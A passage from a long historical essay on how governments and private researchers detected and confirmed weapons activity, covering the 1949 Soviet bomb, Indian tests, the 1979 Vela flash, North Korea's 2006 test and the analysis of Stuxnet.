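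Between 3 and 16 September the Air Weather Service flew 92 special missions, from Guam to the North Pole and from California to the British Isles. The crews collected more than 500 radioactive samples, 167 of them above 1,000 counts a minute. When the cloud was about to leave North America for Britain, AFOAT-1 got Truman's permission to tell the British, who sent up their own planes and found the debris. Burr points out that the next routine British sampling flight was not due until 14 September and might have missed important evidence.

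On 9 September Hillenkoetter gave Truman a short memorandum, now published as *Report of Surveilance* (1949). He listed four possible causes, alone or in combination: an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcano, gases from the American plutonium plant at Hanford carried out to sea and back, and an accident or waste at a Soviet bomb plant. He noted that a volcano in the northern Japanese islands had been active on 2 September. He wrote that nobody had confirmed a man-made explosion and that he was keeping distribution extremely limited.

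His caution was reasonable, though the volcano was already an unlikely explanation because it could account for radioactivity on a filter but not for fresh fission products. An accident at a Soviet plant was harder to rule out, because a reactor makes many of the same isotopes as a bomb.

The Navy's air monitor in Washington detected the debris on 10 September, and its chemists sampled the next rain three days later. Rain on Kodiak was far more radioactive, and special flights carried concentrated samples of it to Washington. Los Alamos irradiated uranium over the weekend of 10 September so that Tracerlab could calibrate its measurement of neptunium, an element that forms when uranium absorbs neutrons. From the calibrated measurement, Tracerlab concluded that the Soviet bomb contained ordinary uranium as well as its plutonium core; the American bomb that destroyed Nagasaki had the same basic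 design.

John Manley of the AEC later said that 95% of the experts working on the data were convinced by 14 September. Two days later, the Research and Development Board ordered a halt to spending on long-range detection. A review panel working since the spring had recommended a budget $1.7 million below what AFOAT-1 had already committed, and officials had approved the cut without knowing what the unit had just found. The board's chairman, Karl Compton, reversed the order once the Air Force explained.

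AFOAT-1 reported on 19 September that it believed a plutonium bomb had exploded between 27 and 30 August. A panel of scientists under Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, then heard from Tracerlab, Los Alamos, the Navy and the British. The panel considered other explanations, found most of them technically unlikely, and reported on 20 September that the evidence was consistent with a bomb like the first American one. It could place the explosion only between the 35th and 170th meridians east, a band that includes most of the Soviet Union and much territory outside it.

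### Where to set the alarm

On 1 August, just over a month before the alert, AFOAT-1 had lowered the alarm threshold for aircraft filters from 100 counts a minute to 50. The first filter, at 85, would not have raised an alarm under the old threshold, but the second filter from the same plane measured 153, and stronger samples followed within two days. The change therefore probably brought the alert forward by a few hours, or at most a couple of days. It would have mattered more if the bomb had been smaller or the plane had only passed through the edge of the cloud.

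A lower threshold means more false alarms, and a long run of them can make a warning system useless, as it did for the Dutch in 1940. AFOAT-1 avoided this even though its first 111 alarms were all false. Part of the reason must be that checking an alarm took little effort. AFOAT-1 had to measure a filter's radioactivity again and perhaps send it to Tracerlab and fly a few more missions, whereas the Dutch would have had to put an army on alert. The false alarms also gave Tracerlab's chemists practice, so by September they knew what harmless samples looked like.

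### How many laboratories, and who should judge

Four groups examined the evidence, but they were not fully independent. Los Alamos and Tracerlab both analyzed filters from AFOAT-1's planes, and Roderick Spence, who led the Los Alamos analysis, had helped Tracerlab improve its methods. If something had been wrong with the planes or the filters, both laboratories could have made the same mistake. The British flew their own aircraft. The Navy collected rainwater and used different chemists, so its results were better evidence against a contaminated plane than another analysis of an Air Force filter would have been.

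The laboratories agreed that a nuclear explosion had occurred but not on how precisely they could date it. The Navy said only that it was probably no earlier than 24 August, and Los Alamos estimated that the debris was at most a month old. Invention & Technology reports that Tracerlab named midnight Greenwich time on 29 August, an hour from the actual time. Some of that accuracy was surely luck, since AFOAT-1 itself claimed only to have dated the explosion to within a four-day range. A later review of the Army's sound recordings found weak signals at two stations, which fixed the place to within 100 miles and the time to within ten minutes.

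Bringing in more people also raised the risk of a leak. In *Documents on the U.S. Atomic Energy Detection System*, Burr writes that the Soviets learned of AFOAT-1's abilities in 1949 from Kim Philby, their agent in the British embassy. It is unclear whether he found out through the consultation with London. Either way, the damage was limited because a country cannot stop the debris from an open-air test from drifting.

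Outside review was useful even though most of the specialists were already convinced, because AFOAT-1 was a poor judge of its own case. It was fighting for its budget, and a Soviet bomb was a strong argument for more money. Its finding also put the first Soviet bomb at least ten months earlier than the agreed intelligence estimate. Bush had no such stake, and Oppenheimer, who sat on his panel, had spent much of the previous two years doubting or restricting the programme. Oppenheimer's agreement made it hard to dismiss the finding as an Air Force attempt to win funding. When Vandenberg, by then the Air Force's chief of staff, wrote to the defense secretary on 22 September, he cited confirmation by scientists from the AEC, Britain and the Navy.

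The panel did not remove every doubt. The best evidence against a reactor accident came later, when the Navy separated plutonium from the Kodiak rainwater and a chemist in California found that its mix of isotopes pointed to an explosion. Waiting for this evidence might have been more rigorous, but it would have caused a delay, and nearly everyone involved had already reached the same conclusion.

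### The five dates

| Date | Event | Days after the test |
|---|---|---|
| The capability exists | 29 August: Soviet test | 0 |
| A responsible office learns of it | 3 September: AFOAT-1 receives Alert 112 | 5 |
| Confirmation | 20 September: Bush panel reports | 22 |
| The public learns | 23 September: Truman's announcement | 25 |
| A defence is in place | None existed | n/a |

The second date depends on which office is meant. Truman himself had Hillenkoetter's memorandum on 9 September, 11 days after the test. Accounts differ on when he received the confirmed finding. Invention & Technology gives 20 September, while *How the U.S. Found Out About Russia's First Nuclear Test* (Lynch, 2019) gives 21 September.

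AFOAT-1 detected the first sign of the test 20 days before the news became public. Confirming it took 17 days, informing the president took about one, and deciding to announce it took two, which left no usable lead time. But Truman chose the day of the announcement, so his advisers could have taken another week if they had needed it, provided that nobody leaked the news and the Soviets kept quiet.

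The United States had much more lead time before the Soviet Union built an arsenal. By Burr's account, the Soviet Union could deliver very few bombs even at the end of 1951, and it began making them in large numbers only in 1953. That left the United States more than two years, so 17 days of careful checking did almost no harm. There was also no emergency defence for the checking to delay, whereas every day matters in deploying one when a software flaw is about to become public.

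The system gave no warning before the test, and Strauss had never proposed that it should. Stalin's government had intended to keep the test secret, and the system prevented that. Without the filters and the rainwater, Washington might have kept planning for a Soviet bomb in 1953 until the second Soviet test in September 1951, unless a spy or a defector had corrected the estimate first.

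## When monitoring missed a nuclear test or left doubt

The filters and rain tanks of 1949 could detect a nuclear test only after it had happened. From the 1960s, satellite photographs of test sites sometimes let analysts spot preparations, as they did before China's first test in 1964. Burr writes that this ability raised expectations the intelligence agencies could not always meet. They failed to foresee India's tests in 1974 and 1998.

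### India, 1974: photographs that nobody examined

India exploded its first nuclear device under the desert at Pokhran, in Rajasthan, on 18 May 1974. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) show that several people had come close to predicting it. In January 1972, State Department analysts warned that India might well hide its preparations successfully, because the United States was making only a modest effort to find them. That June a Japanese diplomat, Ryohei Murata, told the Americans that India had decided to test and would use the Thar Desert, where Pokhran lies. They discounted his report because it was not Tokyo's official view.

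In August 1972 the intelligence agencies put the chances of an Indian decision to test at "roughly even". Officials who reviewed the failure in July 1974 thought the agencies' own evidence supported 60-40. The difference seems minor, since even odds were enough to justify a close watch on the desert. But analysts wrote less and less about the Indian programme over the 20 months before the test, and each group assumed that another was responsible for finding hard evidence. According to the archive's summary of the review, the Intelligence Community Staff's *An Examination of the Intelligence Community's Performance Before the Indian Nuclear Test* (1974), analysts had specifically requested satellite photographs but never asked the photo interpreters to examine them.

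The reviewers blamed the low priority that senior policymakers gave the subject. A study of how to avert an Indian test had gone to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, in September 1972 and stayed on his desk. A second review in 1976 found that the first review's recommendations had had little effect.

### India, 1995: using a warning

In late 1995, satellites photographed new activity at Pokhran. Emails that Burr published show that American officials found the pictures "clear as mud". They puzzled over cables that seemed to change shape from one day to the next, perhaps only because the camera angle had changed.

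The US government acted anyway. In mid-December the American ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed a satellite photograph of the site to Indian Prime Minister Narasimha Rao's principal secretary and warned that a test would backfire. The State Department wanted to keep the matter quiet, but the New York Times published the story on 15 December. President Clinton called Rao, and India did not test.

It is unclear how much the warning achieved. Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, attributes India's retreat to American pressure. But in January 1996 a State Department analyst wrote that it would be "vintage Rao" to let his scientists prepare for a test without authorising one, and Burr thinks that is what happened. The two accounts partly agree, because Rao feared foreign sanctions, among other things. At best, the warning delayed an Indian test by 29 months.

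### India, 1998: the news came from CNN

In March 1998 the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) took office after promising to "induct" nuclear weapons into India's arsenal. Its leader, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, had asked Wisner in 1996, "What if we start underground tests?" On 11 May India exploded three devices at Pokhran, and two days later it announced two more tests.

Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, describes that morning in Brookings' *The Lost Half Century* (2004). The head of the State Department's intelligence bureau heard the news from her deputy, who had learned it from CNN. Talbott then telephoned the deputy director of central intelligence for details, but the deputy director had not heard the news until Talbott told him. The secretary of state and the national security adviser had also learned of it from CNN. The seismic stations run by AFOAT-1's successor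 detected the explosions as they occurred but could not have given any warning.

Satellites might have given a very short warning. CBS News' *How Did CIA Miss Nuclear Blasts?* relays a Washington Post report that a satellite photographed clear preparations six hours before the explosions. None of the analysts responsible for India's nuclear programme were on duty, and they saw the pictures only when they came to work on Monday, after the test. Even if someone had been watching, six hours would have left little time to confirm the evidence, reach the president and pressure Delhi.

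George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, gave a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, ten days to find out what had gone wrong. The full report is secret, but the CIA (1998) published a transcript of Jeremiah's news conference. His main finding was that intelligence analysts and policymakers had both expected the BJP to behave like a Western party, which might drop a campaign promise once it was in office and faced the consequences. Indian officials encouraged this belief by saying they would review national security policy first.

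He also found that satellites were collecting far more than people could examine, leaving "an awful lot of stuff on the cutting room floor". One analyst was regularly assigned to the Indian site. When Jeremiah had ten analysts study the old evidence for five days, they could piece together signs of a coming test. But similar activity had gone on at Pokhran since the early 1990s, so it was hard to tell what was unusual about the last few days before the test. When asked how much of this was an American failure and how much an Indian success, he said "about equal".

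Jeremiah recommended bringing in outside experts, having some analysts argue against the prevailing view, and giving one manager the authority to direct collection across the agencies, and Tenet accepted all of it. However, Richelson calls the explanations for the 1974 and 1998 failures "strikingly similar", and some of the remedies were already law. Best (1998) notes in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* that a 1996 act had given the director more control over collection priorities and created a deputy to help coordinate the agencies. The Senate did not confirm the first such deputy until May 1998, the month of the tests.

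### Did India learn what to hide from the photograph?

Clark (2021), in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*, argues that Wisner's photograph gave the Indians an excellent understanding of what American analysts looked for. In 1998 they worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its usual parking places by dawn. They hid the shafts under netting and the cables under sand and plants, and visiting scientists wore army fatigues. Clark also describes a decoy missile test across the country that drew the satellites away, but he relies on press reports, and Jeremiah gave the story little credence.

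Jeremiah thought that the disclosures of 1995, by the ambassador and in the press, had probably hurt "a little bit", and that seems about right. The photograph may have shown Indian officials that the cables were visible, but they did not need it to think of working at night. It also does not explain why so few Indian ministers knew of the plan, or why American analysts left pictures unexamined. Richelson suggests a different harm, that India's retreat in 1995 may have helped convince analysts that it would hold back again.

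But Jeremiah believed that American pressure had probably prevented a test in 1995 and 1996, and that no warning could have prevented the 1998 tests. If he was right on both counts, the United States made a good trade, because it gained a delay of up to 29 months and lost a warning it could not have used to stop India.

An earlier warning might still have helped with Pakistan, which tested its own bombs 17 days after India. Thomas Simons was then the American ambassador in Islamabad. In an oral history published by ADST, an association that interviews retired diplomats, he recalls that Washington knew almost to the day how long Pakistan's preparations would take. Clinton telephoned the prime minister repeatedly, and officials put together an offer of aid, but Simons did not deliver it until the morning of 28 May, the day Pakistan tested. He thought Pakistan had probably decided to test a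 week earlier.

A government that reveals secret evidence should therefore have a specific decision it hopes to change, and should reveal only as much as it needs to change it. It should also assume that the source will be less useful afterwards and start looking for another. Clark similarly says that after 1995, analysts should have seen the risk of relying heavily on satellite pictures.

### The flash of September 1979

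A nuclear explosion in the air produces two flashes. The fireball shines intensely for about a thousandth of a second, until its shock wave heats the surrounding air enough to make it opaque, hiding the hotter gas inside. As the shock wave spreads and cools, the air clears and the fireball shines through again, this time for longer. American Vela satellites carried light sensors, called bhangmeters, to look for this pattern.

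In the early hours of 22 September 1979, local time, the Vela 6911 satellite recorded a double flash somewhere in a region 3,000 miles across that included the South Atlantic, the southern tip of Africa and part of the Indian Ocean. The National Security Archive's *The Vela Incident* (2006) records that Vela satellites had detected 41 earlier double flashes, and that other evidence had confirmed every one as a nuclear explosion. This impressive record still left room for a false alarm, because even if 7% of such signals were false, 41 genuine ones in a row would happen about one time in 20.

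There were also reasons to doubt this signal. The satellite was ten years old, more than two years past its design life. Its two bhangmeters differed in sensitivity, and during the second flash the ratio between their readings did not match the ratio seen in earlier explosions, as it should have.

Air Force planes searched for debris and found none. CIA staff collected leaves from trees in the region, apparently also without success. A report of fallout in New Zealand rainwater was a false alarm, and seismic records did not help. Some evidence did point to a test. Scientists at the Arecibo observatory in Puerto Rico had noticed an unusual disturbance in the upper atmosphere, and the Naval Research Laboratory traced underwater sounds to the area of the Prince Edward Islands, south-east of South Africa. A researcher also reported iodine-131, a radioactive isotope, in the thyroids of sheep slaughtered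 in Melbourne that November. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so by 1 November only about a thirtieth of any iodine from the explosion would have remained.

Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, appointed a panel of eight scientists under Jack Ruina of MIT, who concluded in May 1980 that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion. They thought it more likely that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off particles that reflected sunlight into the sensors. One member, Wolfgang Panofsky, later called this a "scotch verdict", meaning that nobody had proved a nuclear explosion.

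Many government scientists disagreed. Two Defense Intelligence Agency analysts put the probability that a single meteoroid had caused the signal at less than one in 100 billion. That number is less decisive than it looks, partly because it relied on a rushed study by SRI International, a research institute, which had noted that other meteoroid models were possible. It also needs to be compared with the chance that a real explosion would produce mismatched readings and leave no debris that anyone could find, which is very hard to calculate.

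More recent work has favoured a test. De Geer and Wright (2018), in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, judge a small nuclear explosion plausible, based on radioactive and underwater-sound evidence. Burr and Cohen (2016), in *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*, think it was a test, most likely an Israeli one, possibly with South African help. The case for a test is probably stronger, but no government has admitted to conducting one.

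### What the Carter administration did with the doubt

The administration had strong reasons to prefer the meteoroid explanation. As Burr and Cohen explain, a confirmed Israeli test could have led to sanctions against Israel and endangered its peace treaty with Egypt, which Carter had negotiated and the two countries had signed only six months earlier. A senior defence intelligence official called the panel's report a "whitewash, due to political considerations". This does not show that the scientists were dishonest. One of them, Richard Garwin, had written in October that he would bet two to one on a nuclear explosion, then changed his mind, and historians still do not know why. But Press had limited the panel to technical questions, so its members did not have to consider who might have had a bomb to test.

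The government sensibly started planning before it knew whether the flash was nuclear. In September and October the State Department prepared for a leak, which came in late October. By then the National Security Council's staff had circulated a paper on whether to approach South Africa, inform the Soviet Union or seek UN sanctions. While the panel studied the flash, the council asked the intelligence agencies to assume it was nuclear and consider who could have been responsible.

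The White House handled the public account less well. When the defence analysts' dissent reached the newspapers, it released a lightly censored version of the panel's report, leaving readers to choose between two groups of experts. Carter had written in his diary in February 1980 of "a growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had tested a bomb. Publishing an estimate with odds, like Garwin's bet, and a list of the evidence that could change them would have been more honest and made later revision easier.

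### North Korea, 2006: checking a boast

North Korea announced on 3 October 2006 that it would test a nuclear weapon. Other governments had six days to dissuade it, and failed. On 9 October, it gave China about 20 minutes' notice of the test, and China alerted the United States. That was enough time to tell a few officials to expect the news, but not to change anything.

This time, governments had to check whether the test was real. Seismic stations recorded the shock within minutes, and its pattern showed that an explosion had caused it. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, while an earthquake usually comes from rock sliding along a fault, so they produce different mixtures of waves. But the explosion was equivalent to less than 1,000 tons of TNT, much smaller than the 4,000 tons North Korea had reportedly told China to expect. With great effort, someone could have faked a nuclear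 test that small using ordinary explosives.

Radioactive gas could rule that out, because splitting uranium or plutonium produces xenon, which hardly reacts with anything and can therefore seep out through cracks in the rock. An American plane collected air samples on 11 October, and five days later the Director of National Intelligence announced that they contained radioactive debris from a nuclear explosion. From 21 October, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected xenon-133, which scientists traced back to the test site using wind models. Xenon-133 has a half-life of 5.2 days, so only about a fifth of the original amount was left by 21 October.

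The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on 14 October, before either result was public. It could act without waiting for them because North Korea had itself claimed the test and would have had little ground for complaint if the claim had been false.

### National and shared monitoring

The Yellowknife station is one of 321 planned for a network that governments are building to verify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which prohibits all nuclear explosions.

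| Type of station | Number planned | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Waves through the ground |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low sounds in the air |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sounds in the ocean |
| Radionuclide | 80, half of them also equipped for xenon | Radioactive particles and gas |

The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which shares the data and its own analysis with every country that has signed the treaty. Governments, not the centre, judge whether an event was a nuclear test, and their scientists can check one another's work using the same measurements.

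In 1979 the main evidence came from a secret American satellite, so other governments had to rely largely on what Washington chose to release. In 2006 they could examine the seismic and xenon data themselves. That access mattered more than usual because American claims about Iraq's weapons had recently proved false. Shared data also makes it harder for one government to ignore an awkward result.

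National monitoring still has advantages. The American air samples came ten days before the xenon at Yellowknife, and the treaty's network has no satellites to watch for preparations. But national monitoring often requires other countries' help. After China's 1964 test, Pakistan refused to let American planes use its bases to collect samples because, its president said, "We cannot afford to make any more enemies." The United States planned to get around such refusals by putting refrigerator-sized sampling equipment in its embassies.

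The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force because some of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not. Inspectors therefore cannot use it to demand access to a suspected test site. India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed by 1998 (Gupta and Pabian, 1998), although stations in other countries can detect their tests. Very small explosions may escape notice. No seismic station outside India recorded the two tests India announced on 13 May 1998.

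## Analysing a weapon found by private researchers: Stuxnet

Governments can detect a rival's nuclear test from thousands of miles away, but they have no comparable way to detect a malicious program hidden on someone else's computers. The computers' owners and the security companies they hire are best placed to notice it. Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, had been circulating for more than two and a half years when one such company found it. According to CyberScoop, independent reports attribute the program to the governments of the United States and Israel.

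### A computer that kept restarting

In June 2010 a client asked VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company in Belarus, why its computers kept rebooting. According to Kushner's *The Lessons of Stuxnet*, the cause was a malicious program with a digital certificate that made it appear to come from a reliable company. It spread on USB drives by exploiting a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files.

VirusBlokAda reported its find on 17 June. Symantec, an American security company, gives the later dates in its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, which it revised in February 2011. On 16 July Microsoft warned its customers, and the issuer cancelled the certificate. The next day another security firm, ESET, found a new Stuxnet component carrying a different manufacturer's certificate. Microsoft patched the shortcut flaw on 2 August, 46 days after the Belarusian company's report. That month Symantec identified three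 more unpatched Windows flaws that the program used.

On 20 July Symantec began monitoring the traffic between infected computers and the servers that controlled the program. By late September it had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran, and it worked with CERTs to tell the owners. Each copy of Stuxnet carried a record of the computers it had passed through. Symantec used these records to trace about 12,000 infections to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. The earliest of these infections dated from 23 June 2009, but a version released in March 2010 accounted for 69% of them.

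Kim Zetter, a journalist who wrote a book about Stuxnet, told a hearing, published by the House Committee on Homeland Security as *Fully Operational* (2026), that the attackers "got reckless" and gave the later version too many ways to spread. Symantec was less critical, saying the attackers may have accepted the extra infections as unavoidable because the control systems at Natanz had no internet connection and the program had to reach them through nearby computers and USB drives.

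### From suspected espionage to sabotage

Stuxnet searched every computer it infected for Siemens software that engineers use to control industrial equipment. Researchers first assumed that someone, probably China, was using it to steal factory designs. The mistake was natural because spies and saboteurs need the same access and often use the same tools to get it.

On 6 August, Symantec reported that Stuxnet could insert and hide code on a programmable logic controller, a small computer that runs industrial machinery. It was still unclear which machinery Stuxnet was meant to attack. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, downloaded a copy with his team and concluded that its only target was Iran's nuclear programme. By his account, for months nobody wanted to believe this.

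A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. One version of Stuxnet closed valves to raise the pressure inside the centrifuges, and a later version changed their speed. Both recorded normal readings beforehand and replayed them during the attack, so the operators saw nothing wrong. Both also checked for a particular arrangement of equipment before doing any damage, which spared other factories but also gave the analysts a description of the target.

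One clue that Stuxnet was aimed at Natanz was the motor speed that the code treated as normal, 1,064 cycles a second. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010), Albright, Brannan and Walrond report that a government official gave them the same figure in mid-2008 as the nominal speed of Iran's standard centrifuge, the IR-1. Nobody had found the code by then, so the official could not have fitted his answer to it. But the three analysts could not confirm that Natanz used the makes of motor-control equipment that Stuxnet looked for. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did not know either, because Iran had never let them examine the plant's controls closely enough. Langner later matched the code to the layout of the centrifuges, and Schneier, in *Another Piece of the Stuxnet Puzzle*, called the link conclusive.

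The analysts were rivals as well as colleagues. Langner (2011) complained in February that Symantec had verified many of his results without mentioning him. This rivalry made the findings easier to trust, since neither side had a reason to cover up the other's mistakes. Outsiders could also check the work on their own copies of the program, whereas in 1949 only a few laboratories with security clearances could examine the Air Force's filters. The private analysis was slower, though. The Bush panel confirmed the Soviet test 17 days after the first alert, while 188 days passed between VirusBlokAda's report and the assessment by Albright and colleagues.

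Stuxnet showed the public that code could destroy machinery, but some American officials already knew this. In 1997 a White House advisory committee warned that an intruder could physically destroy equipment in an electrical substation. In March 2007 the Idaho National Laboratory showed in a test that a simulated cyber attack could wreck a large generator. If Stuxnet surprised these officials, it was because someone had used the capability.

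### A thousand centrifuges

The IAEA had cameras at Natanz to track Iran's nuclear progress. Warrick (2011), in *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet cyberattack*, reports that over six months from late 2009 the cameras recorded workers removing more than 10% of the plant's 9,000 centrifuges. Hundreds of new ones then arrived.

The agency's quarterly reports show where the trouble was. Natanz grouped its centrifuges into *cascades* of 164, with 18 cascades to a module. The figures below are for the second module, and Albright and colleagues took them mostly from those reports. Centrifuges in the "under vacuum" column were usually spinning but contained no uranium.

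| Date | Cascades enriching | Cascades under vacuum | Cascades disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| 12 August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 31 January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| 24 May 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

Eleven cascades contain 1,804 centrifuges, but workers can disconnect a machine that still works. Albright and colleagues estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000. Some centrifuges would have failed without Stuxnet. Officials close to the IAEA said that up to 10% could break in a normal year, or about 870 of the 8,692 installed in November 2009. That is about 435 in six months. If the 1,000 include these routine failures, Stuxnet may have destroyed fewer than 600.

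A bad batch of parts could also have caused the failures. Albright and colleagues thought this less likely, because the first module had run relatively well and faulty machines in the second should have failed sooner. They called Stuxnet a "reasonable explanation" and left the question open.

### How much enrichment did Iran lose?

Iran's production figures don't show the significant disruption and delay to its programme that the New York Times attributed to Stuxnet in January 2011, in a report cited by World Politics Review's *Stuxnet and Cyberpower in War*. Natanz made low-enriched uranium faster between November 2009 and February 2010 than before, and kept up the new rate for months. According to the Cato Institute, Iran's stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

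These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Iran had so many centrifuges standing by that it could lose a thousand without producing less. On 2 November 2009, only 24 of the plant's cascades were enriching uranium. They contained 3,936 centrifuges, or 45% of those installed.

Iran did lose some ability to expand its enrichment plant. In an update that the Iran Times quotes, Albright's institute wrote that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion in 2010 but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium. It also estimated that Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1 centrifuges. With 9,000 deployed and about 1,000 already lost in routine operation, Iran could have built another 2,000 to 5,000. Losing a further 1,000 would have used up between a fifth and a half of that reserve.

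Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, goes further and argues that Stuxnet may have helped Tehran on balance. Her reasons, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, are that Iran became more careful about protecting its plants, and that the world believed the programme had suffered a major setback and left it to progress quietly. The first reason is plausible. The second is weaker, because inspectors kept publishing the production figures and newspapers reported in February 2011 that the stockpile was still growing. She also concedes that enrichment might have grown faster without Stuxnet, so nobody can rule out a modest delay.

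### What Iran knew

Iran's engineers could see that centrifuges were failing, but their instruments gave false readings, and Stuxnet hid its code when they inspected the controllers. The inspectors' cameras recorded the broken machines but not the cause. The five dates are unusually uncertain for Iran.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| The capability exists | By November 2007: earliest known version in circulation |
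| A responsible office learns of it | Unknown, probably by 22 August 2010 |
| Confirmation | By 23 November 2010: Iran's nuclear chief says malware reached its nuclear sites |
| The public learns | Between 17 June 2010, VirusBlokAda's report, and 16 July, Microsoft's warning |
| A defence is in place | Unknown: in December 2010 Western experts doubted that Iran had removed Stuxnet |

The August date comes from Symantec, which stopped seeing new infections from Iran on 22 August and thought Iran had most likely blocked the program's traffic. In mid-November the plant briefly stopped enriching. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010) asked in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* whether Stuxnet was the cause, but Iran may equally have stopped to clean its computers. On 23 November Iran's nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, said that vigilance had prevented any harm. Within a week President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad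 admitted to problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges".

If Iran first learned of Stuxnet in the summer of 2010, it had no lead time before the attack. It had replaced the broken centrifuges months before it learned from foreign companies what had probably broken them.

### The authors and the defenders

If the reports about its authorship are right, parts of the American government knew about Stuxnet from the start, while ICS-CERT, the Department of Homeland Security's team for industrial control systems, was publishing advice on how to find and remove it. Advice that helped American power companies do this also helped Iran. Nobody has publicly established whether anyone told ICS-CERT what Stuxnet was. If nobody did, the team had no more warning than the public, although other officials in the same government had known for at least 31 months.

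Stuxnet's creators had a reason to keep quiet. Zetter testified that they wanted to slow Iran's uranium enrichment to buy time for diplomacy, and a detailed warning to thousands of American operators would soon have reached Tehran. Stuxnet's checks also made it unlikely to damage American machinery.

Their silence still left other people exposed to the flaws it used. A criminal program had exploited the shortcut flaw as early as November 2008, and a security magazine had described another of the flaws in April 2009, 17 months before Microsoft patched it. Keeping quiet therefore did not keep these flaws out of other hands. (Governments now have procedures for deciding whether to report such flaws or keep them.)

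The danger that others would imitate Stuxnet was harder to judge. Albright and colleagues warned in December 2010 that hostile countries might feel justified in attacking American facilities, perhaps with modified Stuxnet code. Officials planning the operation could have foreseen this and pressed American operators to protect their controllers. They could have done so without mentioning Iran, since the 1997 warnings and the generator test were reason enough. Officials responsible for both attack and defence will be tempted to put off such advice, because attacks have deadlines, unlike most defensive work. A government can reduce that temptation by giving someone outside the operation the authority to order precautions at home.

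### What changed afterwards

Iran became a much more active attacker. American officials blamed it for a 2012 attack that wiped tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, and for a campaign that disrupted the websites of American banks. Stuxnet gave Iran a motive and an example, but it can't be the whole explanation. Hackers calling themselves the Iranian Cyber Army had already hijacked Twitter's home page in December 2009, and Iran also faced growing economic sanctions.

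The link is weaker still for recent attacks, because by then Iran had many other reasons to build up its hacking forces. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, cited a security firm's finding that attacks by Iranian groups rose by 133% in May and June 2025, but the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June. *Trail of Iran’s fridge hackers traced to US equipment* (Tahir, 2026) reports attacks on American energy and water systems by a group called Shahid Kaveh. *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026) describes evidence that Iranian hackers now use AI in attacks on infrastructure.

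Stuxnet had a clearer effect on industrial security. A federal commission warned in 1997 against connecting oil, gas and electricity controls to the internet, but operators kept connecting them. According to Zetter, most security researchers ignored industrial systems until Stuxnet. They then found serious software flaws, and also design faults that no patch could fix.

Repairs have been slow. In 2013 Zetter reported that a researcher's automated scan had found 30,000 internet-connected systems that anyone could enter without a password, including two hydroelectric plants in New York. In 2012 another researcher discovered that attackers could send false commands to train brakes by radio. The American railway association dismissed the danger for years and will not have a replacement ready before 2027. Energy Central's *What are the unlearned lessons from Stuxnet* (2025) criticises the hearing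 for concentrating on networks, when Stuxnet had done its damage by manipulating physical processes.

Experts had also expected a wave of copies. Zetter dates the first comparable attack to 2015, when hackers shut down 60 Ukrainian substations and cut off power to about a quarter of a million customers. Lindsay, a political scientist, had argued in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that such weapons are hard to build and mostly help strong states. The five-year gap supports him, though states may have had the ability and chosen not to use it. Such weapons may also become easier to build. Amir (2026), in *How the mighty have fallen*, reports that someone has posted a reconstruction of Stuxnet's source code online, apparently made with the help of AI. The code would not work unmodified against most other plants, but it saves an attacker some work.

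The exposure of Stuxnet played a smaller part in the creation of military cyber commands than people often suppose. *In Defense of Stuxnet* (Lewis, 2012) traces cyber attack by armed forces to the 1990s. The US defense secretary ordered the creation of Cyber Command in June 2009, and it began operating in May 2010, a month before VirusBlokAda's report. The exposure of Stuxnet therefore cannot have caused that decision, though it may have helped other countries' armed forces argue for money.

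### Programs that stayed hidden longer

Private analysts took about six months to explain publicly what had probably happened at Natanz. They could start only because Stuxnet had spread far beyond its target, and by then it had probably done most of its damage.

An earlier version was much better hidden. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, found that it was in circulation by November 2007 and spread only through infected Siemens project files. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) says it attacked the valves of six of the 18 cascades in a module, which could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious. Symantec identified this version only around the beginning of 2013, more than five years after it began circulating and well after the later version had become famous.

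In April 2026 the security firm SentinelOne announced that it had found another program, fast16, which had stayed hidden for about two decades. It tampered with the results of high-precision calculation software. The Hacker News (2026) reports that one of its files dates from August 2005. According to Fountain (2026), the likely aim was again to hold back Iran's nuclear programme. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* reports evidence of American authorship, and says that a reference to the program had already appeared in a leak of National Security Agency hacking tools.

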